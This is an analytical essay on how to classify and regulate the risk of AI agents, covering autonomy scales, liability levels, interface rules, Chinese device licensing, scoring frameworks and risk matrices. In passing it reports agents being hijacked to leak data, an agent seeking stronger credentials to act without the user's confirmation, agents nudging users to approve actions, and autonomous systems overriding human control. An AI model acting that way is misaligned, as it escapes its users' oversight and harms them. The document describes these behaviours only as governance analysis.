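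Another provision gives users the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them. This authority is easy to respect when an agent writes a draft, because the user can discard it. It is much harder to respect when the agent emails a customer, because a user who learns of the email afterwards has nothing left to decide. To preserve the user's authority, the agent would have to hold the email until the user had a chance to object, which comes close to requiring authorisation. Read strictly, the provision would prevent agents from taking most irreversible actions alone. The text does not say this explicitly, and regulators may read it more loosely.

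### The argument from ceded control

The simplest case for basing risk levels on autonomy is that people can't prevent mistakes they have no part in. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make this case at length. The authors, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the more risks to people arise. Their scale looks at how much of the program the model directs:

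| Type of system | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't change what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Chooses between paths that a developer wrote | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and what to put into it | Which functions the system performs |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
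| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified the values invoked in these sources, such as accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety, and considered how greater autonomy affects each. In the case of accuracy, a model that makes a factual error may choose the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, the next step builds on that error, and the mistakes accumulate. If the agent can also write its own code, the developer has set no limit on what the error may lead to.

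Attacks get worse in the same way. A criminal who hijacks an agent can instruct it to send out confidential information, then use that information to damage the user's finances and find more victims. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because complete freedom to write and run code could let a system override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which people still partly control.

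The paper describes benefits of autonomy as well as harms. An agent that needs less guidance can save people time and be more useful, for example to a blind person who wants help with a busy staircase. Agents don't get hungry or moody, so they might treat customers more consistently than tired staff do, although the language models behind most agents are inconsistent too.

The obvious objection is that an independent agent may only do harmless work. If s is the share of wrong actions that supervision stops, and p and L are the chance of error and the loss as before, the expected loss per action is

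p × (1 − s) × L.

If an agent that pays salaries has a 1% chance of error per payment and each error causes a loss of €10,000, the expected loss is €100 per payment. A supervisor who stops 90% of the errors reduces it to €10. An agent that organises a music library without supervision, with the same error rate and a loss of €1 per error, would have an expected loss of €0.01.

Both sides are partly right. Ceding control made the salary agent ten times as risky, as Mitchell and colleagues would predict. But even the supervised salary agent is a thousand times as risky as the unsupervised music agent. Autonomy multiplies the risk created by an agent's permissions and setting. It is a good guide for a company deciding how much freedom to give one agent, but a poor one for ranking different agents by risk.

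Giving an agent more control can even reduce risk if the person was the main source of error. An employee who copies bank details by hand may make more mistakes than an agent that reads them from a verified file. Mitchell and colleagues rely on other people's descriptions of agents and don't compare error rates, so their paper cannot show how often this happens.

The paper defines its top autonomy level in two ways. The last row of the table covers agents that write and run new code, which would include coding agents even if a programmer approves every command. Elsewhere, the paper defines fully autonomous agents more narrowly, as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent in a secure sandbox. A company that adopts the scale should use the narrower definition, or it will give its highest autonomy level to coding agents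 that are confined to a sandbox.

### Lessons from automated vehicles

Carmakers and legislators have already worked out what to do when control passes from a person to a machine, and *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) applies their answer to agents. The policy brief comes from the European think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and is mainly about liability, meaning who has to pay when an agent causes harm.

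The model is British law on self-driving cars. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under a 2024 act on criminal liability, the manufacturer or software developer, rather than the person in the driver's seat, is responsible if the car runs a red light while driving itself. The person must still make sure that the car is insured and that passengers wear seatbelts. If the car needs no one in charge, its developer or manufacturer is fully accountable for driving offences.

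Soder and colleagues propose five levels for agents on the same principle. Agents at levels 1 and 2 perform narrow tasks under substantial supervision, and their users would bear most of the liability. An agent at level 5 decides and acts with minimal human intervention, so its developer would bear more of the liability. The level depends on how general the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and environments.

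The brief is less clear about the middle levels. In its summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at level 3, but in a later passage users stay liable up to level 3 and liability shifts from level 4. The brief later uses "in charge" for the users who would be liable, which is confusing because the "user-in-charge" in the 2024 act is excused from liability for the car's driving.

The authors prefer to classify agents by autonomy because a list of high-risk uses works badly for an agent that moves between settings, and a model's capabilities don't show how much control its users keep. They also hope the levels will influence design. If the law held level 5 agents to a higher standard of care, a developer might prefer to build a level 3 or 4 agent that needs the user to approve financial transactions.

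The levels could also help decide when to apply strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Courts usually reserve it for dangerous activities. Soder and colleagues think agents at levels 1 to 3 are unlikely to be dangerous enough, because their range of action is limited. Whether level 4 agents qualify would depend on checks such as limits on where they can work, and level 5 agents might qualify.

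Autonomy levels indicate risk less reliably for agents than for cars. Every car that drives itself on a public road can kill someone, so more autonomy always means that a machine has taken over a dangerous activity. Agents differ far more in what they can do. The clinic's deletion agent, for example, has a single narrow function and would probably get a low autonomy level if an employee started it by hand each month, but it could still do damage by misreading one date.

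Soder and colleagues also acknowledge that cars work in a more bounded domain than agents do. When they wrote, no self-driving cars of the relevant kind were in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the law worked. British law also requires the authorities to approve a self-driving car before anyone uses it, but no comparable approval exists for agents. Because a buyer can't assume that an official has checked the agent, the brief gives users more responsibility for choosing a suitable one.

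Soder and colleagues would reduce the user's liability at the higher levels, where the user has less control, but would not remove it. Otherwise, people could deploy the most autonomous agents carelessly and leave the developers to pay. A retailer that let a level 5 agent set its prices would still have to justify choosing that agent for the job.

Conversely, a developer that wants to avoid liability could add a confirmation box that nobody reads. This would lower the agent's autonomy level on paper and leave the user responsible for everything the box covers. The brief offers a partial defence because it would judge control by how a "reasonable average person" would use the system. Under British car law, similarly, responsibility returns to the driver only after adequate time or warning. A "Proceed?" box at the end of a 40-step task would fail both tests.

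### Approval by habit

A person who approves an agent's actions may do so out of habit. This matters for every scheme that gives an agent a lower rating because its user is an approver or supervisor. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) raises the problem in connection with "watch mode", in which an agent works on a sensitive page, such as a bank account, only under the user's direct supervision. Users may become complacent or distracted while watching. The paper compares this to Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but can't guarantee their attention.

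More approval requests do not necessarily give the user more control. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day. If it requests approval for all of them, the user soon starts approving requests without reading them properly and catches only 20% of the mistakes. If it requests approval for only the ten most dangerous actions, the user reads the requests properly and catches 90% of the mistakes in those actions. If those ten actions account for 60% of the expected harm, requesting approval for them alone prevents 54% of the harm, compared with 20% when the agent requests approval for all 100.

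With these catch rates, the shorter list is better as long as its ten actions account for more than about 22% of the harm. That threshold is easy to meet if the list includes the payments and deletions. But an agent that chooses which actions to ask about could leave out the one that matters, particularly if an attacker has manipulated it. Feng and colleagues describe the same trade-off for watch mode, where missing a sensitive page leaves the user unprotected and triggering too often constantly interrupts the work.

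The figures in this example are invented, and real figures vary with the person and the task. A company can measure its own figures by occasionally inserting a harmless but clearly wrong request, such as an order for 4,000 staplers, and counting how many employees reject it. If employees approve most of these requests, the company should rate the agent as though nobody were checking, because its residual risk is close to its inherent risk.

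### Regulating the interface

If interfaces determine how much control people have, a regulator could set rules for the interfaces, as Feng and colleagues propose. They point to laws that already regulate interfaces in other areas. Marketing emails in the US, the UK, the EU and Canada must contain an unsubscribe button, and privacy laws in Europe and California require websites to offer consent or opt-out controls.

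Such rules can also force developers to change the software behind the interface. For example, a law that requires a working pause button also requires software that can pause. An inspector can check that the button works by using the product. Other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, are harder for users to see or influence.

Feng and colleagues examined 22 agentic systems, drawn from research papers, commercial products and open-source projects, and found six design patterns that a regulator could require:

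| Design pattern | What it lets the user do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | Follow the agent's steps, live or afterwards | The displayed reasoning may not match the real process, and too much detail overwhelms people |
| Control transfer | Pause the agent or take over its task | An action may be half finished when the user steps in |
| Watch mode | Supervise work on sensitive pages while the agent collects less information | Watching does not guarantee attention |
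| Custom rules | Decide which actions need approval | Rules may be ambiguous, or may switch off built-in safeguards |
| Editable memory | See, correct and delete what the agent remembers | A developer can hide the option deep in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | See that the agent is working in isolation, and whether the isolation is holding | A poor measure could make a leaking sandbox look healthy |

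Several of these controls would have helped in the earlier examples. Editable memory would let a purchasing manager find and delete the false bank details from a fraudulent email. A custom rule could require approval for every change of payee but not for repeat orders.

A law that requires a control transfer feature, such as a stop button, also needs to define what the feature does. If a user presses "stop" while an agent is moving money between two accounts, the agent could halt at once, finish the transfer or reverse it. Halting at once might leave the money withdrawn from one account but not deposited in the other.

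Developers already have reasons to adopt many of the patterns, because people like products they can follow and correct. Feng and colleagues still want rules, since a developer might remove a feature for convenience, under market pressure or after a trial in which users clicked faster without it. They would start with the sandbox, where commercial incentives are weakest. Many products show the agent's thoughts, but few show whether the sandbox is still secure.

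The paper also recommends learning from the regulation of "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices that benefit the company. For example, an agent's approval screen could have a large green "Approve" button and a small grey link to the details. The paper warns that agents themselves might subtly nudge users towards approval, so it calls for testing how rules affect real users, to catch any that backfire. Its third recommendation is to prepare national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators to check that the required features work.

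The proposal is reasonable, but the evidence so far concerns what designers can build. It comes from an analysis of existing interfaces, which did not test whether people who had these features caught more mistakes. Because each pattern is a safeguard, it can lower only an agent's residual risk. Interface rules help least with background services, which may run for weeks without anyone opening the interface.

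### Agents built into phones

China has begun to directly regulate one surface, devices with a preinstalled agent. On 6 November 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice covering phones, tablets, wearables and other telecom devices of this kind, Xinhua reported the same day. These devices need a licence to connect to the network, and the notice makes the agent part of the licensing process. In *智能体终端准入新规落地*, an article for the Shanghai Securities News, Li (2026) describes this as the first time such devices have come under systematic network-access rules.

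The device matters because the agent comes preinstalled, so the owner hasn't chosen it as they would an app. It may be able to work across the owner's messages, payments and travel bookings. People's Daily Online (2026), in *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了*, describes phones on which a single instruction can start a task such as sending work messages or ordering a taxi. Li argues that agents are still far from reliable in such an open environment, and that without a check at this stage the risks would pass straight to users. Testing one phone model can also protect everyone who buys it.

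Before the phone gets its licence, tests must verify that the agent works properly with the device, according to National Business Daily (2026), in *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*. The maker must also have the device's fraud risks and anti-fraud abilities assessed. The device must stay consistent with the licensed version, and the maker must report any major change to the ministry and have the device tested further. Agents on these devices should carry a unique identity code so that investigators can trace which agent did what.

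A maker that updates an agent over the internet must submit a plan to the ministry and a report once the update is complete. According to People's Daily Online, it can formally offer the new version to users only after the ministry has organised an expert assessment and gathered opinions. This should stop a maker from getting a licence for a cautious agent and later replacing it with a much freer one. It may also delay fixes for security flaws, and the press accounts don't mention a faster route for urgent repairs.

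Under another rule, app stores are to have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether they consent to agents using their apps. An agent may not operate an app without that consent, even if the phone's owner permits it. For example, an agent told to order dinner through a particular app may be unable to do so because the restaurant platform has not agreed. The rule protects apps whose designers never planned for automated users, but it could also let a large platform shut out a rival company's agent for commercial reasons.

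The notice has been issued, but neither Xinhua nor People's Daily Online gives a start date for the duties. Neither describes any grading of agents by danger. The test is whether a device comes with an agent, so a watch whose agent only sets alarms would need to go through the same process as a phone whose agent can pay bills. An agent in a browser on an office computer could reach the same bank account as the phone's agent without being part of a telecom device.

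On the day the ministry released the notice, China's industrial internet research institute published a list of ten risks from agents. According to People's Daily Online, one of them is that an agent may look for more powerful credentials and use them to continue its task without the user's confirmation. This leaves no approval record and can lead to dangerous operations such as deletions. Even a careful owner can't prevent it, because the agent never displays a request that the owner could refuse. The phone's operating system has to block the attempt, and testers can check whether it does before the phone goes on sale.

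## Combining several factors into one risk level

An agent often gets different risk levels on the four factors. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices is not used for anything listed as high-risk, but it can spend the company's whole bank balance. To give the agent one overall level, the company needs a rule for combining the four ratings, and the choice of rule can affect that level as much as the ratings do.

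### Four aggregation rules

Suppose the company rates each factor from 1 to 3 and gives the invoice agent 1 for sector, 1 for breadth of impact, 3 for functions and 2 for supervision. Suppose also that an average below 1.5 means low risk and an average of 2.5 or more means high risk. Three of the four common rules then give three different levels:

| Rule | How it works | Level of the invoice agent |
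|---|---|---|
| Gate | One listed feature decides | Low, if the list covers only sensitive uses |
| Highest rating | The worst rating decides | High |
| Average | The mean of the ratings decides | Medium, with an average of 1.75 |
| Likelihood times severity | The expected harm decides | Depends on the estimates |

A gate assigns a risk level to any agent that has a listed feature. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses works roughly this way. This method depends on the list being complete, because it misses dangerous agents that have no listed feature.

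Taking the highest rating is like putting a gate on every factor. It treats a 3 as equally serious on every factor, and any number of 2s as less serious than one 3. The result also depends on how many factors the company rates. If each factor has a 10% chance of scoring 3, independently of the others, a company using four factors will rate 34% of its agents high, and one using twelve will rate 72% high.

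Extra factors can lower an average. If the company adds eight factors on which the invoice agent scores 1, the average falls from 1.75 to 1.25 and the level from medium to low, although the agent can still empty the account. Using an average means accepting that low scores make up for high ones at a fixed rate. Weights can change the rate, but someone has to justify them.

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected harm if both are actual quantities. Under this rule, only expected harm matters, so a certain loss of €50 counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing €50 million, although a company could absorb the first and might not survive the second.

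### TrustX ARC

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* shows how these rules work in a complete scheme. It applies to agents that organisations build for themselves. The first two steps do not affect the risk level. An assessor records the agent's type, industry and region, then checks it for six properties of agency: a goal, perception, action, repeated cycles, adaptation to feedback and a defined stopping point.

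The assessor next chooses one of the five autonomy levels based on the user's role. Levels 1 and 2 correspond to low risk, levels 3 and 4 to medium, and level 5 to high. The main part of the assessment is a set of twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3:

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
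| Decision scope | One task | A whole function or domain | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | A team or department | The enterprise or the public |
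| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines a limited amount | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences |
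| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | External paths or several tools |

The framework averages the scores, leaving out any dimension that doesn't apply to the type of agent, and also records the highest score. The final level follows from these rules:

| Level | Condition | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, audit logs, basic human oversight |
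| Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
| High | Any score is 3, or the autonomy level is 5 | Third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |

Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also raise an agent to medium if it is on the borderline between low and medium.

The deployment sector has little influence on the risk level in TrustX ARC. The assessor records the industry but doesn't score it. A final checklist covers matters such as personal data and credit decisions, but it affects only the recommended controls. Deciding who gets a loan therefore doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, as it does under the EU AI Act, although the regulated data the agent uses probably would.

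The paper includes the average to separate low risk from medium, but under the published conditions the average never changes the level. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and a highest score of 2 already makes the agent medium-risk, while a 3 makes it high-risk. The borderline provision has a similar problem. Because one score of 2 is enough for medium, the provision could apply only to an agent whose scores are all 1, and such an agent isn't borderline. An assessor could therefore determine the level from the highest score and whether the agent is at autonomy level 5.

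The paper's own illustrative scores fit this simpler rule. They describe typical configurations of seven types of agent, not particular products:

| Type of agent | Autonomy level | Average | Highest score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 2.33 | 3 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 2.08 | 3 | High |
| Physical agent | 5 | 1.92 | 3 | High |
| Decision support system | 1–2 | 1.42 | 3 | High |
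| Transaction agent | 3 | 1.25 | 2 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete) | 1 | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |

The decision support system illustrates the rule's main strength. It only advises people, so most of its scores are low, but it may use regulated medical or financial data. Averaging the scores would hide that exposure and give the system a low rating.

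The transaction agent's rating is harder to defend. The paper describes this type of agent as able to execute purchases and payments, and the rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Yet the example scores it 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises, and 1 for reversibility. A 3 for action authority would have made it high-risk. Instead, it has the same risk level as a code-completion tool. The paper acknowledges that scoring is subjective, which is a bigger problem when a single score can decide the level.

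The autocomplete tool's rating is another inconsistency. The tool is rated medium in the example because it remembers the session and may see confidential code, but under the framework's extension for coding assistants, a tool that only suggests code should be low-risk. Low risk requires a 1 on every dimension, and none of the seven examples meets that requirement.

### Whether the caution is justified

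The first of two invented agents drafts notices about events and opening hours for a public library, and a librarian approves them. It works in one system with public information and has no memory. It scores 3 for blast radius because the notices reach the public, and 1 on the other eleven dimensions. Its average is 14 ÷ 12, or about 1.17, but its risk level is high.

The second agent updates confidential contract records in several of a company's systems. It carries out multi-step tasks, supervises other agents and makes changes that staff can only partly undo. An employee can intervene but doesn't approve each change. The agent scores 2 on all twelve dimensions, so its average is 2.0 and its risk level is medium.

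The library may therefore need third-party validation and board approval for an agent that might print the wrong closing time. The company can run the records agent with a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. Averaging the factors with the cut-offs used for the invoice agent would rate the library agent low risk and the records agent medium risk.

TrustX ARC justifies its approach with the principle that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". This is convincing when the single property is enough to cause serious harm. For example, an agent that can irreversibly delete patient records is dangerous even if it has no memory and works in only one system.

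Public reach, by contrast, multiplies whatever harm an agent can do, and the library agent can't do much. Long-term memory is similar. An agent that permanently remembered its user's favourite font would score 3 for persistence and be high-risk. The rule treats these properties as dangerous on their own.

The paper considers the objection that its rule is too restrictive and might discourage useful products. Its example is ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which the paper credits with large efficiency gains. It answers that early warnings prompt developers to add safeguards, and that products built without regard to governance won't survive once the rules become binding. The paper offers no data for this prediction. Even if it is correct, a company that rates most of its agents high-risk still has to decide which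 ones to review first.

The rule isn't cautious enough for the records agent. An error that passes through several systems and can only be partly undone may be worse than one serious flaw in an isolated agent. A better rule would let a score of 3 set the overall level only on dimensions that can cause serious harm alone, such as action authority and reversibility. It would count public reach or long-term memory only in combination with something harmful, and it would raise the level of an agent with many scores of 2. The cut-offs would need testing against real incidents.

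A group of agents gets the highest risk level of any member. This rule accounts for a dangerous agent in an otherwise harmless group, but it can miss a danger that arises from the combination. If a support agent and the billing agent that issues refunds for it are both medium-risk, the pair is also rated medium-risk, even though an attacker who deceives the support agent can reach the company's money.

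The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that deploy agents, handles this case better. It treats agents that work together as one system and limits a called agent to the permissions that it and its caller both hold. The billing agent would then have to refuse the refund, because the support agent has no authority to issue one. The playbook also warns that a system can break company policy even if every part of it is certified.

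### Why multiplying ranks is unsafe

Many organisations rate likelihood and severity as ranks and multiply the ranks. Suppose an agent might wrongly close a customer's account (severity 3, likelihood 1) or send a customer the wrong form (severity 2, likelihood 2). The products are 3 and 4, so sending the wrong form seems to be the greater risk.

Ranks record only an order. A company could label its three ranks 1, 2 and 5 without changing which is higher. The product would then be 5 for the closed account and 4 for the other mistake, so the closed account would become the greater risk without any new information about either mistake.

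The company has to know what the ranks stand for to order the risks correctly. Suppose likelihood ranks 1 and 2 mean 0.1% and 1%. If severity ranks 2 and 3 mean losses of €10,000 and €1 million, the closed account has an expected loss of €1,000 and the wrong form €100. If those severity ranks instead mean losses of €200 and €300, the expected losses are €0.30 and €2, and the order reverses. Multiplying the ranks gives each risk the same score under both sets of losses.

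Averaging ranks has the same defect. Both mistakes average 2 with the original labels, but the closed account moves ahead, 3 to 2, when the top rank is relabeled 5. Taking the highest rank is safer because the closed account comes first under either set of labels, as long as both scales use the same set.

Adding ranks puts risks in order of expected harm in one special case, when each step up either scale is a tenfold increase, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The two mistakes would then have equal expected harm and equal sums, but multiplying the ranks would still place one above the other. The GovTech capability framework avoids the problem by setting separate minimum scores for impact and likelihood.

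### Cox's critique of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell gives a risk level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). Very different risks can fall into the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. An organisation also can't rely on the categories to decide how best to divide its money among safeguards. Because severity is a matter of judgement when the consequences are uncertain, two users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

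Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", ranking risks less accurately than random ordering would, when likelihood falls as severity rises. Suppose a matrix treats likelihood and severity as low below 0.5 and high above it, and rates a risk low if both are low and medium if only one is high. If likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity, every risk rated medium has a smaller expected loss (likelihood times severity) than every risk rated low.

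A risk with a severity of 0.7 has a likelihood of 0.05, so its expected harm is 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium. A risk with a severity and likelihood of 0.375 has an expected harm of about 0.14, four times as much, but the matrix rates it low. Every medium risk in this example has a lower expected harm than every low one, so using the matrix to rank a medium risk against a low one is worse than tossing a coin, because it always gives the wrong order.

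This pattern is common because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents, which makes those accidents rare. It probably applies to the residual risk of agents too. For example, a company might let an agent make small purchases freely but require checks on large payments, so that small losses are frequent and large ones are rare.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that people could catch from blood transfusions. They took frequencies from Canadian reports for 1987 to 1996 and rated severity using criteria from Britain's National Health Service. The more severe infections were generally rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, which is the condition Cox warned about.

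The matrix nevertheless ranked the real infections correctly, since every infection in the medium category had a higher calculated risk than any in the low category. The low category covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3, which supports Cox's point that a matrix can hide large differences. To find a wrong ranking, the researchers had to generate extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these points fell in the medium category with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, although a virus in the low category had an estimated risk of 10.

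Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using matrices, but only as one input to decisions. The study is reassuring about one set of hazards, but twelve infections can't show how often matrices fail elsewhere. None of the real infections fell into the upper categories, probably because blood services had already dealt with the worst risks, so the study couldn't test the matrix where mistakes would matter most.

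Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that matrices are useful in practice because they get people in a workshop talking about risks, which can be more useful than the rating itself, and make priorities somewhat more consistent. In a reply to Cox and other critics, he accepts most of their findings but argues that a poorly defined matrix, studied apart from its inputs, doesn't represent real use. This partly answers the coin-toss example, which has only four cells, but real matrices can also have logical faults. A review of the petroleum industry in JPT found that most of the papers it examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

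Other critics want to replace ranks with numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, with value ranges and probability distributions that carry the uncertainty through the whole analysis. A company may have little data on how often a new agent fails, but even a wide range, such as between one wrong payment in 100 and one in 10,000, is more informative than a likelihood rank of 2.

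One compromise keeps the matrix but bases it on probabilities. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) does this for multi-level public warnings, using probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity. Its method also lets forecasters check their warnings against what happened. A company could do the same with an agent by predicting its error rate before launch and comparing that with the error rate in its logs. Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, would rather spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time checking that the critical safeguards work.

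### Keeping the ratings separate

An assessor can publish a profile, which reports each rating separately, instead of combining the ratings into one score. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a profile of four properties, each graded from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far the agent can act without outside control. Efficacy is how much it can change its environment. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple aim to generating goals of its own, and generality ranges from mastering one task to performing every kind of human cognitive work.

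They illustrate the profiles with four older systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude with tools scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on every property, so it can't rank lower under any choice of weights. The Waymo car and Claude are harder to compare, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality. Of the six possible pairs, three have a clear order, and the order of the other three depends on which properties matter most.

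Each property calls for different safeguards. An agent rated 1 for autonomy may need only periodic review, while one rated 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Agents with high efficacy need impact assessments and stronger safety measures. People can check whether an agent has met a simple goal, such as summarising a document, by comparing its output with a person's summary, but complex goals require more advanced verification. An agent's generality helps show whether rules for one sector are enough.

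The profile still contains some aggregation, because efficacy combines the agent's impact with the type of environment it works in:

| Impact | Simulated environment | Mediated by people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Apart from the top row, each grade is the sum of two ranks, minus one. Adding the ranks means assuming that moving from a simulation to a mediated environment adds as much risk as moving from minor to intermediate impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grades as heuristics. They acknowledge that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility might be worth including.

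The table also has no obvious column for software that acts directly on other software. The invoice agent moves money without a human intermediary, but it doesn't handle physical objects. If an assessor puts it in the mediated column with an intermediate impact, its efficacy score is 3, the same as a robot vacuum cleaner with a minor physical impact.

*Nature* published a version of the paper in August 2026. According to the Chinese news report *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (凤凰网, 2026), the framework is still conceptual and has no operational measures. It is also unsettled who should draw up the profiles and define the grades. Until this is settled, two assessors could give the same agent different profiles, so separating the ratings doesn't remove the subjectivity that Cox found in matrices.

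The World Economic Forum published a profile with seven dimensions in November 2025. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper it wrote with the consultancy Capgemini, describes an agent as follows:

| Dimension | What it records | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The agent's task | Navigates rooms and cleans floors |
| Role | Specialist or generalist | Specialist |
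| Predictability | Whether the same input gives the same output | Deterministic |
| Autonomy | How far it decides when and how to act | Medium |
| Authority | What it has permission to do | Low |
| Use case | Where and for whom it works | Household cleaning |
| Environment | Simple or complex conditions | Moderate |

Separating autonomy from authority is the most useful part of this profile. The vacuum cleaner chooses its own route but can only sense, move and clean. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, contrasts it with a personal assistant that can use sensitive data on several platforms and act for its user, and so needs much more scrutiny. Both autonomy and authority are design choices, so if the assistant seems too risky, its owner can let it draft messages but not send them. Unlike a "high risk" label, the profile shows which setting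 to change.

The white paper treats classification on the seven dimensions as an input to a separate risk assessment, where the assessor estimates likelihood and impact to determine how dangerous an agent is. In the example of a self-driving car, they combine likelihood and impact into a score and weight it by the car's autonomy and authority, but the white paper doesn't give the weights. Each organisation still has to choose its own rule for combining these factors.

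### What a regulator loses without a single level

A regulator could attach duties directly to parts of a profile, such as continuous monitoring for any agent with an autonomy grade of 4 or more. This would often be more precise than a single level, because the library agent could avoid safeguards meant for agents that act alone. But duties that depend on several properties at once are harder to set this way, because four properties with six grades each make 1,296 possible profiles, and a law can't set out separate duties for all of them.

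Without a single level, the regulator also loses a simple way to decide which agents to inspect first. An inspector with time for 20 agents out of 500 has to rank them, but half the pairs in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's small table have no clear order. If the law provides no rule for combining the factors, each inspector will use their own. Companies then can't predict the result or challenge the weights in court, and two inspectors may treat the same agent differently.

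The Forum's own work shows how hard it is to do without an overall risk level. Its 2026 playbook keeps a detailed profile of each deployment, including which actions the agent may take, which it may take only under certain conditions, and which the company prohibits. But the playbook also requires a "justified risk tier", which determines how much evidence the company needs before launch and who must approve the release.

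The playbook advises companies to align these tiers with their existing risk categories. That suits a company whose managers already know what its categories mean, but a bank may rate as "medium" what a retailer rates as "high". To compare the two companies, a regulator has to publish one rule for both. If it also requires each company to publish the ratings behind an agent's risk level, anyone can see, for example, that the library agent is high-risk only because the public reads its notices.

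## When a risk level has to be revised

A risk level describes an agent as it was on the day of the assessment. The agent can later become more dangerous even if its name, provider and contract stay the same.

### One office assistant, three changes

Suppose a company gives an AI office assistant to the 20 people on its customer service desk. The assistant reads their email and drafts replies, and the employees send them. Three changes follow within a year.

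In March, an administrator connects the assistant to the payment system so that it can issue refunds, but an employee must approve each one. In June, the team leader finds the approvals tedious and switches them off. In September, the company opens the assistant to all 2,000 employees, 400 of whom handle refunds. The table is based on the assumptions that each person who handles refunds has five a week, that 1% of refunds are wrong at a cost of €200 each, and that approval catches 90% of the mistakes.

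| Stage | Factor that moves | Refunds per week | Expected weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | None | 0 | €0 |
| Refund tool added | Functions | 100 | €20 |
| Approvals switched off | User interface | 100 | €200 |
| Opened to all employees | Breadth of impact | 2,000 | €4,000 |

The last two changes multiply the loss by 200, although neither gives the assistant a new ability. Each might look minor to the person who makes it. The June change raises only the residual risk, so a company that records only inherent risk would miss it. The September change may also put the assistant in a different deployment sector, because the new users include the human resources department.

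A company can require a review before anyone adds a tool or changes a setting. This doesn't work for memory, which grows a little every day. After a year, the assistant may hold thousands of customers' complaints and addresses, although nobody decided to collect them. The company needs a fixed review date to catch this. It also needs a contract that requires the provider to announce model updates, since an update can suddenly change the assistant's error rate.

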